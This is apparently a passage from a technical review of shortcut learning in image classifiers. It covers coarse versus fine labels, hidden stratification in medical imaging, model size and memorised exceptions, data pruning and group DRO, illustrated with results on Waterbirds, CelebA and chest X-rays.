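The team studies a two-layer convolutional ReLU network trained on easy images with cross-entropy. At the start, a few units happen to respond to each feature, about as strongly for common features as for subclass features. If a class has $k$ subclasses, the common feature appears in all of its images but each subclass feature appears in only one in $k$, so the detectors for the common feature grow about $k$ times as fast.

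Cross-entropy then prevents the slower detectors from catching up. The loss becomes small once the response to the common feature reaches the order of $\log d$, where $d$ is the number of values in a patch. At that point the response to a subclass feature is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\log d}{k} ,$$

which approaches zero when there are many subclasses. The network labels nearly all easy images correctly. Its error rate on hard images stays above a fixed level for as long as the theorem follows the training, which is any number of steps polynomial in $d$.

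With subclass labels, every image under one label contains both features, so both sets of detectors grow at similar speeds. Each class's coarse score is the highest score among its subclasses. The error then approaches zero on both easy and hard images if $k$ is at most $d^{0.4}$.

Both kinds of feature in this model are core features, and the training set contains no hard images. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this exaggerates the effect. The theorem also does not cover backgrounds, but a similar count for Waterbirds suggests what would happen to a background feature. The table gives the relative size of the first gradient step on three weights of a linear classifier, assuming that weights start at zero and features equal 1 when present and 0 when absent. The species feature belongs to one waterbird species with 24 photographs.

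| Feature | Two labels, "waterbird" score | 200 labels, score of that species |
|---|---|---|
| Water background | 436 | 17 |
| Feature of the one species | 12 | 24 |
| Feature shared by all waterbirds | 556 | 18 |

With two labels, the step for the water background is 36 times as large as the step for the species feature. With species labels it is only about 0.7 times as large, but the classifier still starts to learn the background. The first column also shows that coarse labels disadvantage only the rarer features. A clearly visible feature shared by pelicans, puffins and grebes would get a larger step than the water even with two labels. The count assumes that all features are equally easy to extract, which isn't true of real backgrounds and birds.

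### Experiments with coarse and fine labels

Experiments on label granularity, the level of detail in a set of labels, are older than this theory. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification*, trained the same network on either coarse or fine labels. They scored both versions on the coarse labels, converting each fine prediction to its coarse class. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 fine labels.

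| Task | Labels in training | Test accuracy, coarse | Test accuracy, fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, all classes | 20 or 100 | 85.04% | 85.05% |
| CIFAR-100, animals only | 10 or 50 | 81.42% | 83.44% |
| CIFAR-10, animal or vehicle | 2 or 10 | 98.42% | 99.20% |
| ImageNet, fruit or vegetable | 2 or 17 | 89.65% | 93.15% |

Chen and colleagues explain the gains with a hypothetical case. If every cat in the training set has visible whiskers and no dog does, a network can separate the two by whiskers alone, but it then fails on a cat whose whiskers are hidden. To tell breeds apart, it must also use ears and tails. The team suspects that fine labels did not help on the full CIFAR-100 because 20 coarse labels already make a network learn many features. Adding a layer to the coarse-trained network raised its accuracy on that task to 86.33%, so something other than the labels was limiting its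 accuracy.

How the subclasses were grouped into classes also mattered. The team split the ten CIFAR-10 labels into two classes arbitrarily, in one case putting birds, dogs, frogs and horses with ships and trucks. Fine labels then improved accuracy by as much as 2.78 points, compared with 0.78 for the natural division into animals and vehicles. Birds and trucks share few features, so this result is consistent with the theory of Hong and colleagues.

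Hong and colleagues ran larger experiments on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs with a biological hierarchy of labels. They trained a ResNet-34 on 500,000 photographs using labels from one level of the hierarchy, then fine-tuned it to recognise the 11 broadest groups. The baseline used the 11 broad labels in both stages, to match the amount of training, and had an error of 5.25%. Pretraining on 1,103 labels lowered the error to 4.79%, and using 6,485 labels did not lower it further. In a second experiment, they trained a vision transformer to classify whether ImageNet pictures showed living things. Pretraining on 21,843 labels instead of two lowered the error from 7.90% to 6.56%, though the team had the resources for only one run per level.

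These figures are all averages over the test set, so a drop from 5.25% to 4.79% could come from photographs in which the background misleads the network or from pictures that are difficult for unrelated reasons, such as blur. None of the studies described here directly tests whether coarse labels encourage shortcuts, which would require training one network on coarse labels and another on fine labels for the same images, then comparing their worst-group accuracy.

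Waterbirds would be a convenient dataset for comparing coarse and fine labels. An experimenter could train one network on the two class labels and another on 200 species labels, using the same pictures, then convert the species predictions to classes and compare the results for waterbirds on land. A third network trained on randomly assigned subclass labels would control for the number of outputs. One difficulty is that the dataset has few photographs per species, and Hong and colleagues found that fine labels help less when each subclass has few images.

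### Hidden stratification

Medical researchers encountered the problem when evaluating classifiers. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) use "hidden stratification" for unrecognised subsets within a labelled class on which a classifier may perform differently. "Lung cancer", for example, covers solid and partly solid tumours in different parts of the lung.

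The main case in "Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging" is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The study used an existing network trained on CXR14, a dataset of 112,120 chest X-rays labelled for 14 conditions. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then marked whether each pneumothorax case in the test set had a drain.

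The team measured performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random positive scan a higher score than a random negative one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The AUC was 0.87 for pneumothorax overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Drains appeared in 80% of the positive test scans, so the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already treated, rather than on untreated patients, whose condition can be fatal.

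The three figures are not exactly consistent. If the team had used the same negative scans throughout, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of the two subset AUCs, about 0.91, so the comparisons may have used different negatives. The 0.17 gap between the subsets is large enough that this discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion that performance differs.

It is harder to say how much of the gap comes from the classifier using the drain as a shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did not test the classifier on scans with the drain edited out. They had expected better performance on scans with drains because these scans are more common, drains are easy to see, and the labels are more accurate. Their other datasets show that performance can differ between subsets without any spurious attribute. In X-rays of bones and joints, the classifier did better on metal implants than on degenerative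 disease, although implants were rarer.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use "subclass" for any such subset. In Waterbirds terms, pneumothorax without a drain is a minority group, because the drain is a spurious attribute and not a kind of pneumothorax. Finer medical labels would not necessarily have exposed this group, since radiologists could have divided the class by the size or position of the collapse and still mixed treated and untreated patients under each label. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) makes the related point that, in medical imaging generally, the subsets on which systems fail do not always match the information hospitals record.

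### Recovering subclasses from a trained network

If nobody has labelled the subclasses, the network's own features may still distinguish them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the pneumothorax scans by their features using k-means, which sorts points into a chosen number of clusters. They picked out one cluster with many errors and one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the scans in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. They found nothing useful when they applied the same method to the bone X-rays.

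Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, turned the idea into a training method called GEORGE. They distinguish two causes of poor accuracy on a subclass. Some subclasses are inherently hard because they resemble another class, and no training method can fix that. Others do badly because they are rare and ERM minimises the average loss. They illustrate the second cause with an example that has two subclasses per class. As the rare subclasses become rarer, the worst-subclass accuracy of a regularised linear classifier falls towards zero. Group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group, approaches 100% worst-subclass accuracy on the same data if given the subclass labels.

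GEORGE estimates the missing subclass labels in order to use group DRO:

1. It trains an ordinary network on the coarse labels.
2. It takes the features from just before the last layer and compresses them to a few dimensions.
3. It clusters the features of each class separately and chooses the number of clusters automatically. Standard clustering tended to miss small clusters, which are often the rare subclasses with poor accuracy, so the method also splits large clusters further and discards splits that look spurious.
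4. It trains a new network with group DRO, using the clusters as groups, and keeps the version with the best accuracy on the worst validation cluster.

Sohoni and colleagues tested GEORGE on four image tasks. It reduced the error rate on the worst subclass by 22% on average, while group DRO with the true subclass labels reduced it by 51%. Accuracy on GEORGE's worst cluster was also a better estimate of the true worst-subclass accuracy than overall accuracy was, with less than half the estimation error on average.

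Much of the shortfall seems to come from the features. When the team clustered features from a network pretrained on a much larger set of images, the results improved substantially and in some cases nearly matched group DRO with true labels. The coarse-trained features had apparently kept only part of the information about subclasses. However, because the two networks also differed in the amount of training data, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels.

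If a classifier is more accurate on one subclass than another, its features must retain some information about which subclass an example belongs to. If the two subclasses had identical distributions in feature space, the last layer would treat them identically and their accuracies would be equal. A larger accuracy gap implies a larger difference in the features, but the guarantee can be weak in practice. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of one subclass and 60% of another, and the two are equally common. Guessing an example's subclass from whether the classifier was right would succeed only 65% of the time, so the gap does not guarantee that the subclasses form clean clusters. The argument also does not apply to training photographs once the network labels all of them correctly, because the accuracies are then equal.

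*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) raises another objection to clustering in feature space. Training encourages deep networks to ignore nuisance variables, such as differences in how a scanner produced the image, but these variables may define the subset of images on which the classifier fails.

### Class collapse

In the extreme case, which researchers call class collapse, a network trained on coarse labels would map every member of a class to the same point in feature space, so its features would not distinguish the subclasses.

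Cross-entropy can favour this outcome. With two classes and last-layer weights $w$, the loss on an image with features $h$ is $\log[1 + e^{-y\,w \cdot h}]$. Suppose that the features can have a length of at most $R$, for example because weight decay keeps the network's outputs small. The loss is then lowest when $h$ points exactly along $w$ or exactly against it:

$$h = y\,R\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert} .$$

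The formula contains the label $y$ but nothing else about the image. A network flexible enough to map each training image to any point would put all waterbirds at one point and all landbirds at another.

Complete collapse in the derivation also depends on the limit on length. Without it, any part of $h$ perpendicular to $w$ has no effect on the loss, so the loss itself does not remove subclass differences in those directions. Training may also stop long before the network's features reach the optimum. Finally, the formula covers only training images. If test photographs collapsed in the same way, every waterbird would get the same score, and accuracy would be the same for waterbirds on land and on water. The Waterbirds network had very different accuracies on the two groups, so its features for test photographs had not collapsed.

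Chen and colleagues illustrated partial collapse by plotting the features of CIFAR-10 test images in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that keeps similar points close together. A network trained on ten labels produced separate clusters for the kinds of animal and vehicle, while one trained on two labels produced a merged cloud for each of the two classes. t-SNE distorts distances, so a merged cloud does not mean that the features coincide.

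This seems to conflict with the chest X-ray result, where a coarse-trained network kept drained and undrained cases apart. A network may keep the distinctions that help it predict the label, which could explain both results. A drain is evidence of pneumothorax, but knowing whether an animal is a cat or a deer does not help separate animals from vehicles. Coarse training would then preserve spurious attributes better than it preserves subclasses. The evidence for this is thin, consisting of one plot and one clustering experiment on different kinds of images.

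### Finer labels built automatically

Some methods generate finer labels and train on them directly. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, use a captioning model to describe each training image and collect the nouns and adjectives as candidate attributes. For each class and attribute they compare the classifier's accuracy on images with the attribute, $M_{\text{with}}$, and without it, $M_{\text{without}}$:

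$$\text{score} = \tanh \left| \log \frac{M_{\text{with}}}{M_{\text{without}}} \right| .$$

If a classifier correctly labels 60% of landbird images that contain a pool and 95% of those that don't, the score for "pool" is 0.43. The score is zero when accuracy is the same with and without the attribute. It is calculated on training images, so a network that had memorised the whole training set would score zero for every attribute.

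Zheng and colleagues then cluster the images by their attribute scores, usually into three groups, and give each combination of class and cluster its own label. The network learns to predict these labels from batches that represent the clusters equally. Without any group labels, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 87.3% on Waterbirds, compared with 66.4% for ERM, and 81.2% on CelebA, compared with 45.7%.

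When the team removed parts of the method one at a time, balanced sampling within each class mattered most, so these results do not show that finer labels were responsible. The information calculation suggests why balancing matters. Suppose the clusters matched the four true groups of Waterbirds. A label such as "waterbird on land" includes the background, so knowing the background would remove 77% of the uncertainty about the label, compared with 69% for two classes. With equal numbers from each group, it would remove 50% and would no longer help predict whether the bird is a waterbird. Labels that follow the spurious attribute help mainly by making it possible to balance the data, whereas species labels would change which features reduce the loss.

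In *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) build finer labels from the classifier's mistakes. Their network splits each class into an easy branch for the training images it gets right and a hard branch for those it gets wrong, then splits the branches again in the same way. If a first classifier follows the background in 98% of cases and the background matches the label in 95%, minority examples, whose background doesn't match the label, make up about 72% of its mistakes. In the experiments, 82% of the landbirds on water and 73% of the blond men ended up in hard branches. Only 47% of the images of benign skin lesions without a coloured patch did, so the method does not find every minority group.

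Automatic labels can also miss the subclasses that matter. Hong and colleagues replaced the biological labels of iNaturalist with clusters of features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Clustering each of the 11 groups separately gave an error of 5.14% at best, only slightly below the baseline's 5.25%. Clustering the whole dataset at once gave errors above the baseline, and random labels gave errors above 6%. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that randomising 10% of CIFAR-10's fine labels within each class made training on them worse than training on coarse labels.

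### When finer labels bring their own shortcuts

The calculation for Waterbirds assumed that the background depends only on the class. In natural photographs, it may also depend on the species. Puffins nest on sea cliffs and grebes live on lakes, so a detailed background can reveal much more about the species than about the label "waterbird". If each of 200 species had its own kind of scene, the background would remove all 5.30 nats of uncertainty about the species.

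Spawrious comes close to this situation in the tasks where each breed of dog has its own background. In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured worst-group accuracies of 63% to 78% for ERM on these tasks, so breed labels did not prevent the failure. Hong and colleagues used natural photographs, in which animals and their habitats are correlated, and still found lower average errors with fine labels. But their training and test photographs came from the same source, so a habitat shortcut could have contributed to the improvement.

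Liu and colleagues instead use a word coarser than the task's labels, "bird", to specify the core feature in Waterbirds-100%, where every waterbird appears on water and every landbird on land. The same images and labels could be used to train a classifier for backgrounds, so the training data alone cannot determine whether the bird or the background is the core feature.

The SupER method uses CLIP to map the regions of each training image that correspond to the class label, such as "bird". SupER compresses the image into a list of features and divides the list into two parts, with a classifier on each. A penalty during training makes the first classifier rely on the regions that CLIP marked and the second on everything else. At test time, SupER discards the second classifier.

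| Training set | ERM, worst group | SupER, worst group | ERM on birds without backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 5% exceptions | 64.9% | 84.4% | 85.6% |
| Waterbirds, no exceptions | 46.4% | 79.7% | 83.0% |

The last column shows results for networks that Liu and colleagues trained and tested on the bird alone. SupER scores within about three points of these networks even when the training data contains no exceptions.

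SupER shows that robustness does not always require finer labels. The network still learns from "waterbird" and "landbird" and gets a coarser word in addition, so the result is not evidence that coarser training labels are better. The word helps by pointing to a region of the image, which a class label alone does not do. Liu and colleagues prefer a coarse word for this because CLIP has its own spurious correlations, which are more severe when the prompt is the finer label. A word can also be too coarse. On Spawrious, changing the prompt from "dog" to "animal" lowered worst-group accuracy by 4.8 points on average.

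## Model size and the memorisation of exceptions

A network with enough weights can fit every training photograph, including the exceptions that contradict the shortcut, whatever labels it trains on. The network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds did this but still failed on many new exceptions. It may have classified most training photographs by their background and memorised the exceptions, recognising them by details that do not recur, such as a particular branch or the angle of a wing. A very small network has too few weights to memorise the exceptions, so larger models might rely more on shortcuts.

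### Larger models and weighted groups

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa and three co-authors tested this by training models of increasing size. In their main experiments they did not use plain ERM. They divided each example's loss by its group's share of the training set, $\hat p_g$, so that all four groups counted equally:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\hat p_{g_i}}\,\ell(x_i, y_i) .$$

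When every group in Waterbirds has equal total weight, one waterbird on land counts as much as 62 landbirds on land, and the background no longer helps to predict the label.

For CelebA, the team trained a ResNet-10, a 10-layer network, and varied its width from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they passed each photograph through a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18, multiplied the resulting features by a random matrix and set negative results to zero. They trained only a linear classifier on these "random features" and varied model size by changing the number of random features from 1 to 10,000.

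| Model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, width 1 | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, large widths | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds, 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, models that fit all training examples | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error fell as model size increased on both datasets, so an engineer who looked only at the average would choose a large model. The large models had the highest error on blond men and waterbirds on land, the smallest group in each dataset.

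The Waterbirds experiment also rules out differences in image representation as an explanation, because every classifier used the output of the same fixed ResNet-18. The larger classifiers could have used the patterns that worked for the model with 90 features and memorised only the photographs that those patterns got wrong, but training led them to a different solution.

### Counting the memorised examples

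To find out which properties of the data matter, the team built an artificial dataset of 3,000 examples, 90% of them in the majority groups. Each example has 100 core inputs, which equal the label ($+1$ or $-1$) plus noise with a variance of 100, and 100 spurious inputs, which equal the attribute plus noise with a variance of 1. The team again trained a linear classifier on random features and upweighted the minority groups. A small model had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, while the error of large models levelled off at about 55%. When the team replaced the spurious inputs with noise centred on zero, a large model had the lowest worst-group error.

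Averaging the 100 core inputs reduces the standard deviation of their noise from 10 to 1, so the best rule that uses only these inputs is still wrong for about 16% of examples. Averaging the spurious inputs reveals the attribute almost without error. A model that must fit every training example can start from either rule and memorise the examples that rule gets wrong. The team hypothesises that training favours the solution with less to memorise. The table gives a rough count for 3,000 examples under three settings.

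| Majority share | Spurious noise variance | Left to memorise with the shortcut | Left to memorise with the core inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 300 | 480 |
| 50% | 1 | 1,500 | 480 |
| 90% | 100 | 680 | 480 |

Only the first row favours the shortcut. These counts are a rough guide, since a real model can combine both kinds of input, but the simulations followed the same pattern. Increasing model size did harm only when the majority groups were much larger than the minority groups and the spurious inputs were sufficiently informative relative to the core inputs. When the groups were equal in size, large models had a lower worst-group error than all the small ones.

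The team then proved a version of the argument for a linear classifier. Each example has one core input, one spurious input and a long list of noise inputs with squared length $\sigma^2$. As in the model of Puli and colleagues, the classifier can memorise an example by adding a multiple of its noise to the weights. Raising a margin by $m$ in this way adds $m^2/\sigma^2$ to the squared norm of the weights. The norm therefore grows with the number of memorised examples. For suitable constants $\gamma_1$, $\gamma_2$ and $\gamma_3$, with $n_{\min}$ for the number of exceptions, the two strategies satisfy

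$$\lVert w_{\text{shortcut}} \rVert^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2} , \qquad \lVert w_{\text{core}} \rVert^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2} .$$

The first bound grows with the number of exceptions, and the second grows with the size of the whole training set because a noisy core feature is wrong for some examples in every group. If exceptions are rare enough, relying on the shortcut takes a smaller norm, so the maximum-margin classifier uses it. Puli and colleagues assumed a perfect core feature, which leaves nothing to memorise, so in their setting the classifier prefers the shortcut only if the shortcut's input is large.

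The theorem applies only to training sets with at least 100 exceptions and no more than one exception per 2,001 examples, so the set must contain over 200,000 examples. Under these conditions, a classifier with enough noise inputs has a worst-group error of at least two thirds. With no noise inputs and unlimited data, the upweighted classifier has an error below one quarter. Exceptions in Waterbirds are about a hundred times as common as the theorem allows, so the evidence for realistic proportions comes from the simulations and the image experiments.

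### Why discarding examples works better than upweighting them

Upweighting loses its effect once a model can fit all the training examples. At a large margin $m$, an example with weight $c$ has a loss of about

$$c\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln c)} ,$$

so the weight acts like a fixed reduction of the margin. For a weight of 62 the reduction is about 4.1. As the margins grow during training, this offset becomes negligible, and a linear classifier approaches the same maximum-margin direction as it would under plain ERM. A model too small to fit everything has to leave some errors, and the weights then determine where those errors fall.

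The team discarded majority examples by subsampling, which means randomly cutting every group to the size of the smallest one. This left 224 photographs in Waterbirds and 5,548 in CelebA, less than 5% of each training set. In the balanced subset the shortcut is wrong half of the time, so a model that used it would have to memorise half of the examples to fit the data.

After subsampling, larger models did better on average and in the worst group. On CelebA, a large network trained on the subset had an average error of 11.1% and a worst-group error of 15.1%. The small upweighted network, trained on all 162,770 portraits, had errors of 11.3% and 25.6%. Like upweighting, subsampling in this form requires a group label for every training example.

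### Shortcuts in small models

A model does not need spare capacity to learn a shortcut. The same team found that plain ERM gave a poor worst-group error at every model size. Upweighting helped small models, but the benefit disappeared in large ones. Memorisation therefore helps explain why an overparameterised network can keep its shortcut even at zero training error, but it cannot be the only reason the network learns the shortcut.

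In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) studied plain ERM in more detail. They varied the depth and width of several image and text networks, started some from pretrained weights and others from random ones, and trained them until they fitted nearly all the training data. Larger models did no worse on the worst group in any of these comparisons. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet-152 had a worst-group error about 18% lower than a pretrained ResNet-18. Size made no difference for networks trained from scratch, and on CelebA it made little difference even with pretraining.

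Pham and colleagues also repeated the random-features experiment on Waterbirds without upweighting. The worst-group error fell as they added features, then levelled off at about 50%. This is close to the errors of the large upweighted models, which is consistent with the argument that weights stop having an effect when a model can fit all the training data. The improvement in pretrained networks is harder to attribute to size, because a larger network may also have learned better features during pretraining.

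Bombari and Mondelli offer another theoretical explanation of how model size affects reliance on shortcuts. They prove that regression with random features behaves like linear regression with a penalty on the squared norm, and that the strength of this effective penalty depends on the number of random features. Because such a penalty makes the model rely on the spurious features, their theory links model size to shortcuts under plain ERM, without any upweighting or count of memorised examples. Their result is for squared loss, so it does not directly apply to classifiers trained with cross-entropy.

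### Balancing the classes of pretrained models

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that the effect of size on pretrained models depends on how the engineer balances the training data. They balanced only the classes, such as waterbirds and landbirds, because this requires no group labels. They compared three ways of doing so:

- Subsetting discards examples from the larger class.
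- Upsampling draws examples of the smaller class more often.
- Upweighting multiplies their loss.

On CelebA, upsampling and upweighting helped at first, but worst-group accuracy then fell until it was no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues believe that the network overfits the blond men. There are few of them, and because they belong to the smaller class, both methods multiply the influence of each of their portraits. Subsetting avoided this decline. It discards only portraits of people who are not blond, which by a rough calculation raises the share of blond men from 0.85% to about 2.9%.

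Subsetting hurt performance on Waterbirds. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.31 to 1, so cutting them to the same number leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water backgrounds. Discarding landbirds until the ratio was 2 to 1, then upsampling waterbirds to balance the classes, worked better and gave a worst-group accuracy of 81.1%. Whether discarding data helps therefore depends on which class contains the rare group, which is not an issue when the group labels are known.

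They then fine-tuned pretrained image and text models with 3.4 million to 101 million weights. With suitable balancing, larger models were generally more accurate on the worst group, by up to 12 points among models that fitted every training example. On Waterbirds and CelebA, accuracy kept improving well past the size at which models reached 100% training accuracy. Without balancing, or with the wrong balancing method, accuracy stayed flat or declined as models grew.

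These results conflict with a general rule that large models are worse on minority groups, but they fit the two conditions from the simulation. Balancing can make the groups less unequal, and good pretrained features may represent the bird with less noise, which leaves less to memorise. LaBonte and colleagues mention the second possibility but say a full explanation is still missing.

### Looking for memorised exceptions inside the network

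If a network memorises exceptions, some units may do more of the memorising than others. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) searched for such units in a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. They chose the channels (the outputs of single filters) with the largest weights or the largest gradients for a group, zeroed up to three of them and remeasured accuracy on the training set. Accuracy changed by up to 12.0 percentage points in the minority groups, equal to 22 of the 184 landbirds on water, and by up to 2.2 points in the majority groups.

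An alternative explanation is that minority photographs lie closer to the decision boundary, where any disturbance changes more predictions. In that case, accuracy on new minority photographs should also have changed, but it stayed fairly stable, which favours memorisation.

A more serious limitation is that this network had memorised few of its exceptions. In the training set, it correctly labelled only 88 of the 184 landbirds on water and 39 of the 56 waterbirds on land. Its accuracy on new photographs was about 12 points lower in each group, and this gap is a better guide to how much it had memorised than training accuracy alone. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about networks that fit every exception.

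You et al. also fine-tuned the network to keep its features the same when the most influential 0.01% of channels were removed. Worst-group accuracy rose by 16.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.8 on CelebA. Fine-tuning also changed the loss and how the network learned from pairs of altered images, so the gains can't be attributed to removing memorisation alone.

The influential channels were spread over several layers, including early ones. *FairDropout* (2025) cites evidence that memorisation can occur at any depth, although researchers once thought it happened mainly in the last layers. *Out of Spuriousity* (Le, 2025) reports that a fully trained network contains a subnetwork that classifies using only core features. If so, a network can learn a shortcut and memorise the exceptions without losing what it has learned about the object.

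### The examples that teach the shortcut

The counting argument implies that majority examples with an unclear core feature are important, because the shortcut saves the model from memorising them. Mulchandani and Kim (2025) tested a similar idea in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and used its errors early in training to rank the images by difficulty. They then drew a line through 100 images of one class, 0.2% of the training set, and trained a new network. At test time they drew the same line through images of another class.

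The new network misclassified almost none of the test images with a line when the 100 images were the easiest of their class. When they were the hardest, it assigned nearly all of those test images to the class that had the line in training. It learned the line early on in both cases, but later stopped relying on it only when the 100 images were the easiest. The number of images with the spurious attribute was the same, so the outcome depended on how clearly those images showed their objects. Unlike in Waterbirds, the network had no exceptions to memorise, because no other class had the line in training.

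Mulchandani and Kim found a similar effect in a CelebA task where the label was gender and only men wore glasses in training. Removing the hardest tenth of the men with glasses substantially improved accuracy on women with glasses, but removing up to 97% of them, starting with the easiest, did not help.

This suggests discarding hard examples as a repair, but how to do so depends on the strength of the shortcut. If the shortcut is weak, the images that contain it are spread evenly from easy to hard, and discarding the hardest images of each class removes the harmful ones without group labels. In Waterbirds the shortcut is strong. A waterbird with an unclear body is still easy for the network to classify if it stands on water. Most of the hardest images are exceptions, which should stay in the training set. Mulchandani and Kim therefore used group labels there and discarded hard examples only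 from the majority groups. Worst-group accuracy was 90.9%, compared with 74.8% for ERM, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 92.5%. They also made the two classes equal in size, which probably accounts for part of the gain.

### Choosing a smaller training set

Engineers also discard data to save computing time, often keeping only the examples with the highest difficulty scores. One common score, EL2N, is the Euclidean distance between the network's predicted probabilities and the correct label. A network that relies on the background makes large errors on exceptions, so keeping high-scoring examples might balance the groups by accident.

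Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, tested five scores on ten image and text datasets. Scores based on a network's errors or uncertainty did tend to pick out minority examples. Scores based on distances between pretrained features carried little information about the groups in the more realistic datasets. To measure the correlation left in a subset, the team used

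$$\max_{y,a} \frac{P(a \mid y)}{P(a)} ,$$

which is 1 when label and attribute are independent and about 3.7 for the Waterbirds training set. Some methods lowered this value by favouring difficult examples, but the models trained on those subsets were not reliably better on the worst group. The proportions of the groups therefore do not settle how robust a model will be. One likely reason is that the hardest examples in any group include mislabelled and unclear pictures, from which a network learns little about the core feature.

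*Mind the Tail* (Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the outcome varies between datasets. The table gives worst-group accuracy for a ResNet-50 trained on a tenth of the data.

| Training data | Waterbirds | Spawrious |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 80.1% | 76.3% |
| 10%, chosen at random | 52.3% | 63.8% |
| 10%, highest EL2N scores | 31.0% | 74.6% |
| 10%, method of Zhang and colleagues | 68.6% | 74.3% |

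Selecting by EL2N was much worse than random selection on Waterbirds and much better on Spawrious. Zhang and colleagues instead split the features of a pretrained network into thousands of visual concepts, such as a texture or a type of background, and add images whose concepts are still rare in the subset. Each further image with the same concept counts for less, so the method favours variety without any group labels. Their subset was the best of those they compared on Waterbirds at this size, but it was 11.5 points below the full training set.

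Fazla and Hashemi argue that a single difficulty score cannot work on such data because the background dominates it. They showed that a photograph's EL2N score changes considerably when they remove the background from the dataset. Their alternative uses two networks. The first learns the shortcut, because after each pass through the data it gives an example with loss $\ell$ the weight

$$\lambda = e^{-\ell/\text{median}(\ell)} .$$

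An example with the median loss gets a weight of 0.37, and one with ten times that loss gets 0.00005, so the exceptions have almost no effect on training. The second network trains with the first one's log-probabilities added to its scores, which pushes it to learn what the shortcut doesn't explain. Each network's accumulated losses give separate difficulty scores for the background and the bird.

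An ordinary network trained on a tenth of Waterbirds, chosen by these scores, had a worst-group accuracy 11.33% higher than with standard training on all the data. Zhang and colleagues found no subset of that size that performed as well as the full dataset, although their ERM baseline of 80.1% is high for Waterbirds and left less room for improvement.

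## What repair methods show about where the bias lies

Training on a better subset of the photographs leaves the network and the loss unchanged. Other repairs change the loss, refit the last layer or alter the pixels, so each one tests a different explanation of why a network relies on the background. They also differ in what the engineer must know beforehand, from which group each training photograph belongs to, to a rough outline of the bird in a few hundred of them.

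### Group DRO

ERM minimises an average in which the 56 waterbirds on land carry 1.2% of the weight. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of the worst group instead. In the form that Sagawa and colleagues use, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta) ,$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights of the network and $n_g$ for the number of training photographs in group $g$. The size of a group no longer matters, only its average loss. Like worst-group accuracy, the objective covers every possible mixture of the groups.

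The worst group can change from one step to the next, which makes it hard to minimise the maximum directly. The algorithm therefore keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group and shifts weight gradually towards groups with a high loss. For an example from group $g$ with loss $\ell$, one step is

$$q_g \leftarrow q_g\, e^{\eta_q \ell} , \qquad q \leftarrow \frac{q}{\sum_{g'} q_{g'}} , \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla_\theta \ell ,$$

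where $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ are step sizes. The earlier example of a classifier that puts more weight on the background than on the body had a loss of 0.018 on majority photographs and 2.13 on minority ones. Suppose these losses stayed constant, the four groups started with equal weights and $\eta_q$ were 0.01. After 100 updates for each group, each minority group would have a weight of about 0.45 and each majority group about 0.05. A waterbird on land would then change the network about eight times as much as a landbird on land with the same gradient. In real training the minority losses fall in response, and the weights stop shifting.

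An older algorithm picked the group with the highest loss at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. They prove that their gradual version converges when the loss is convex, but the loss of a deep network is not convex. The gradual version takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

### Why group DRO needs a constraint

Group DRO did not work reliably until the team also prevented the network from fitting all its training photographs. To do this, they tried either a penalty on the squared weights, 10,000 times the usual strength on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA, or early stopping, which ends training after a small number of passes. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

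| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, to convergence | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

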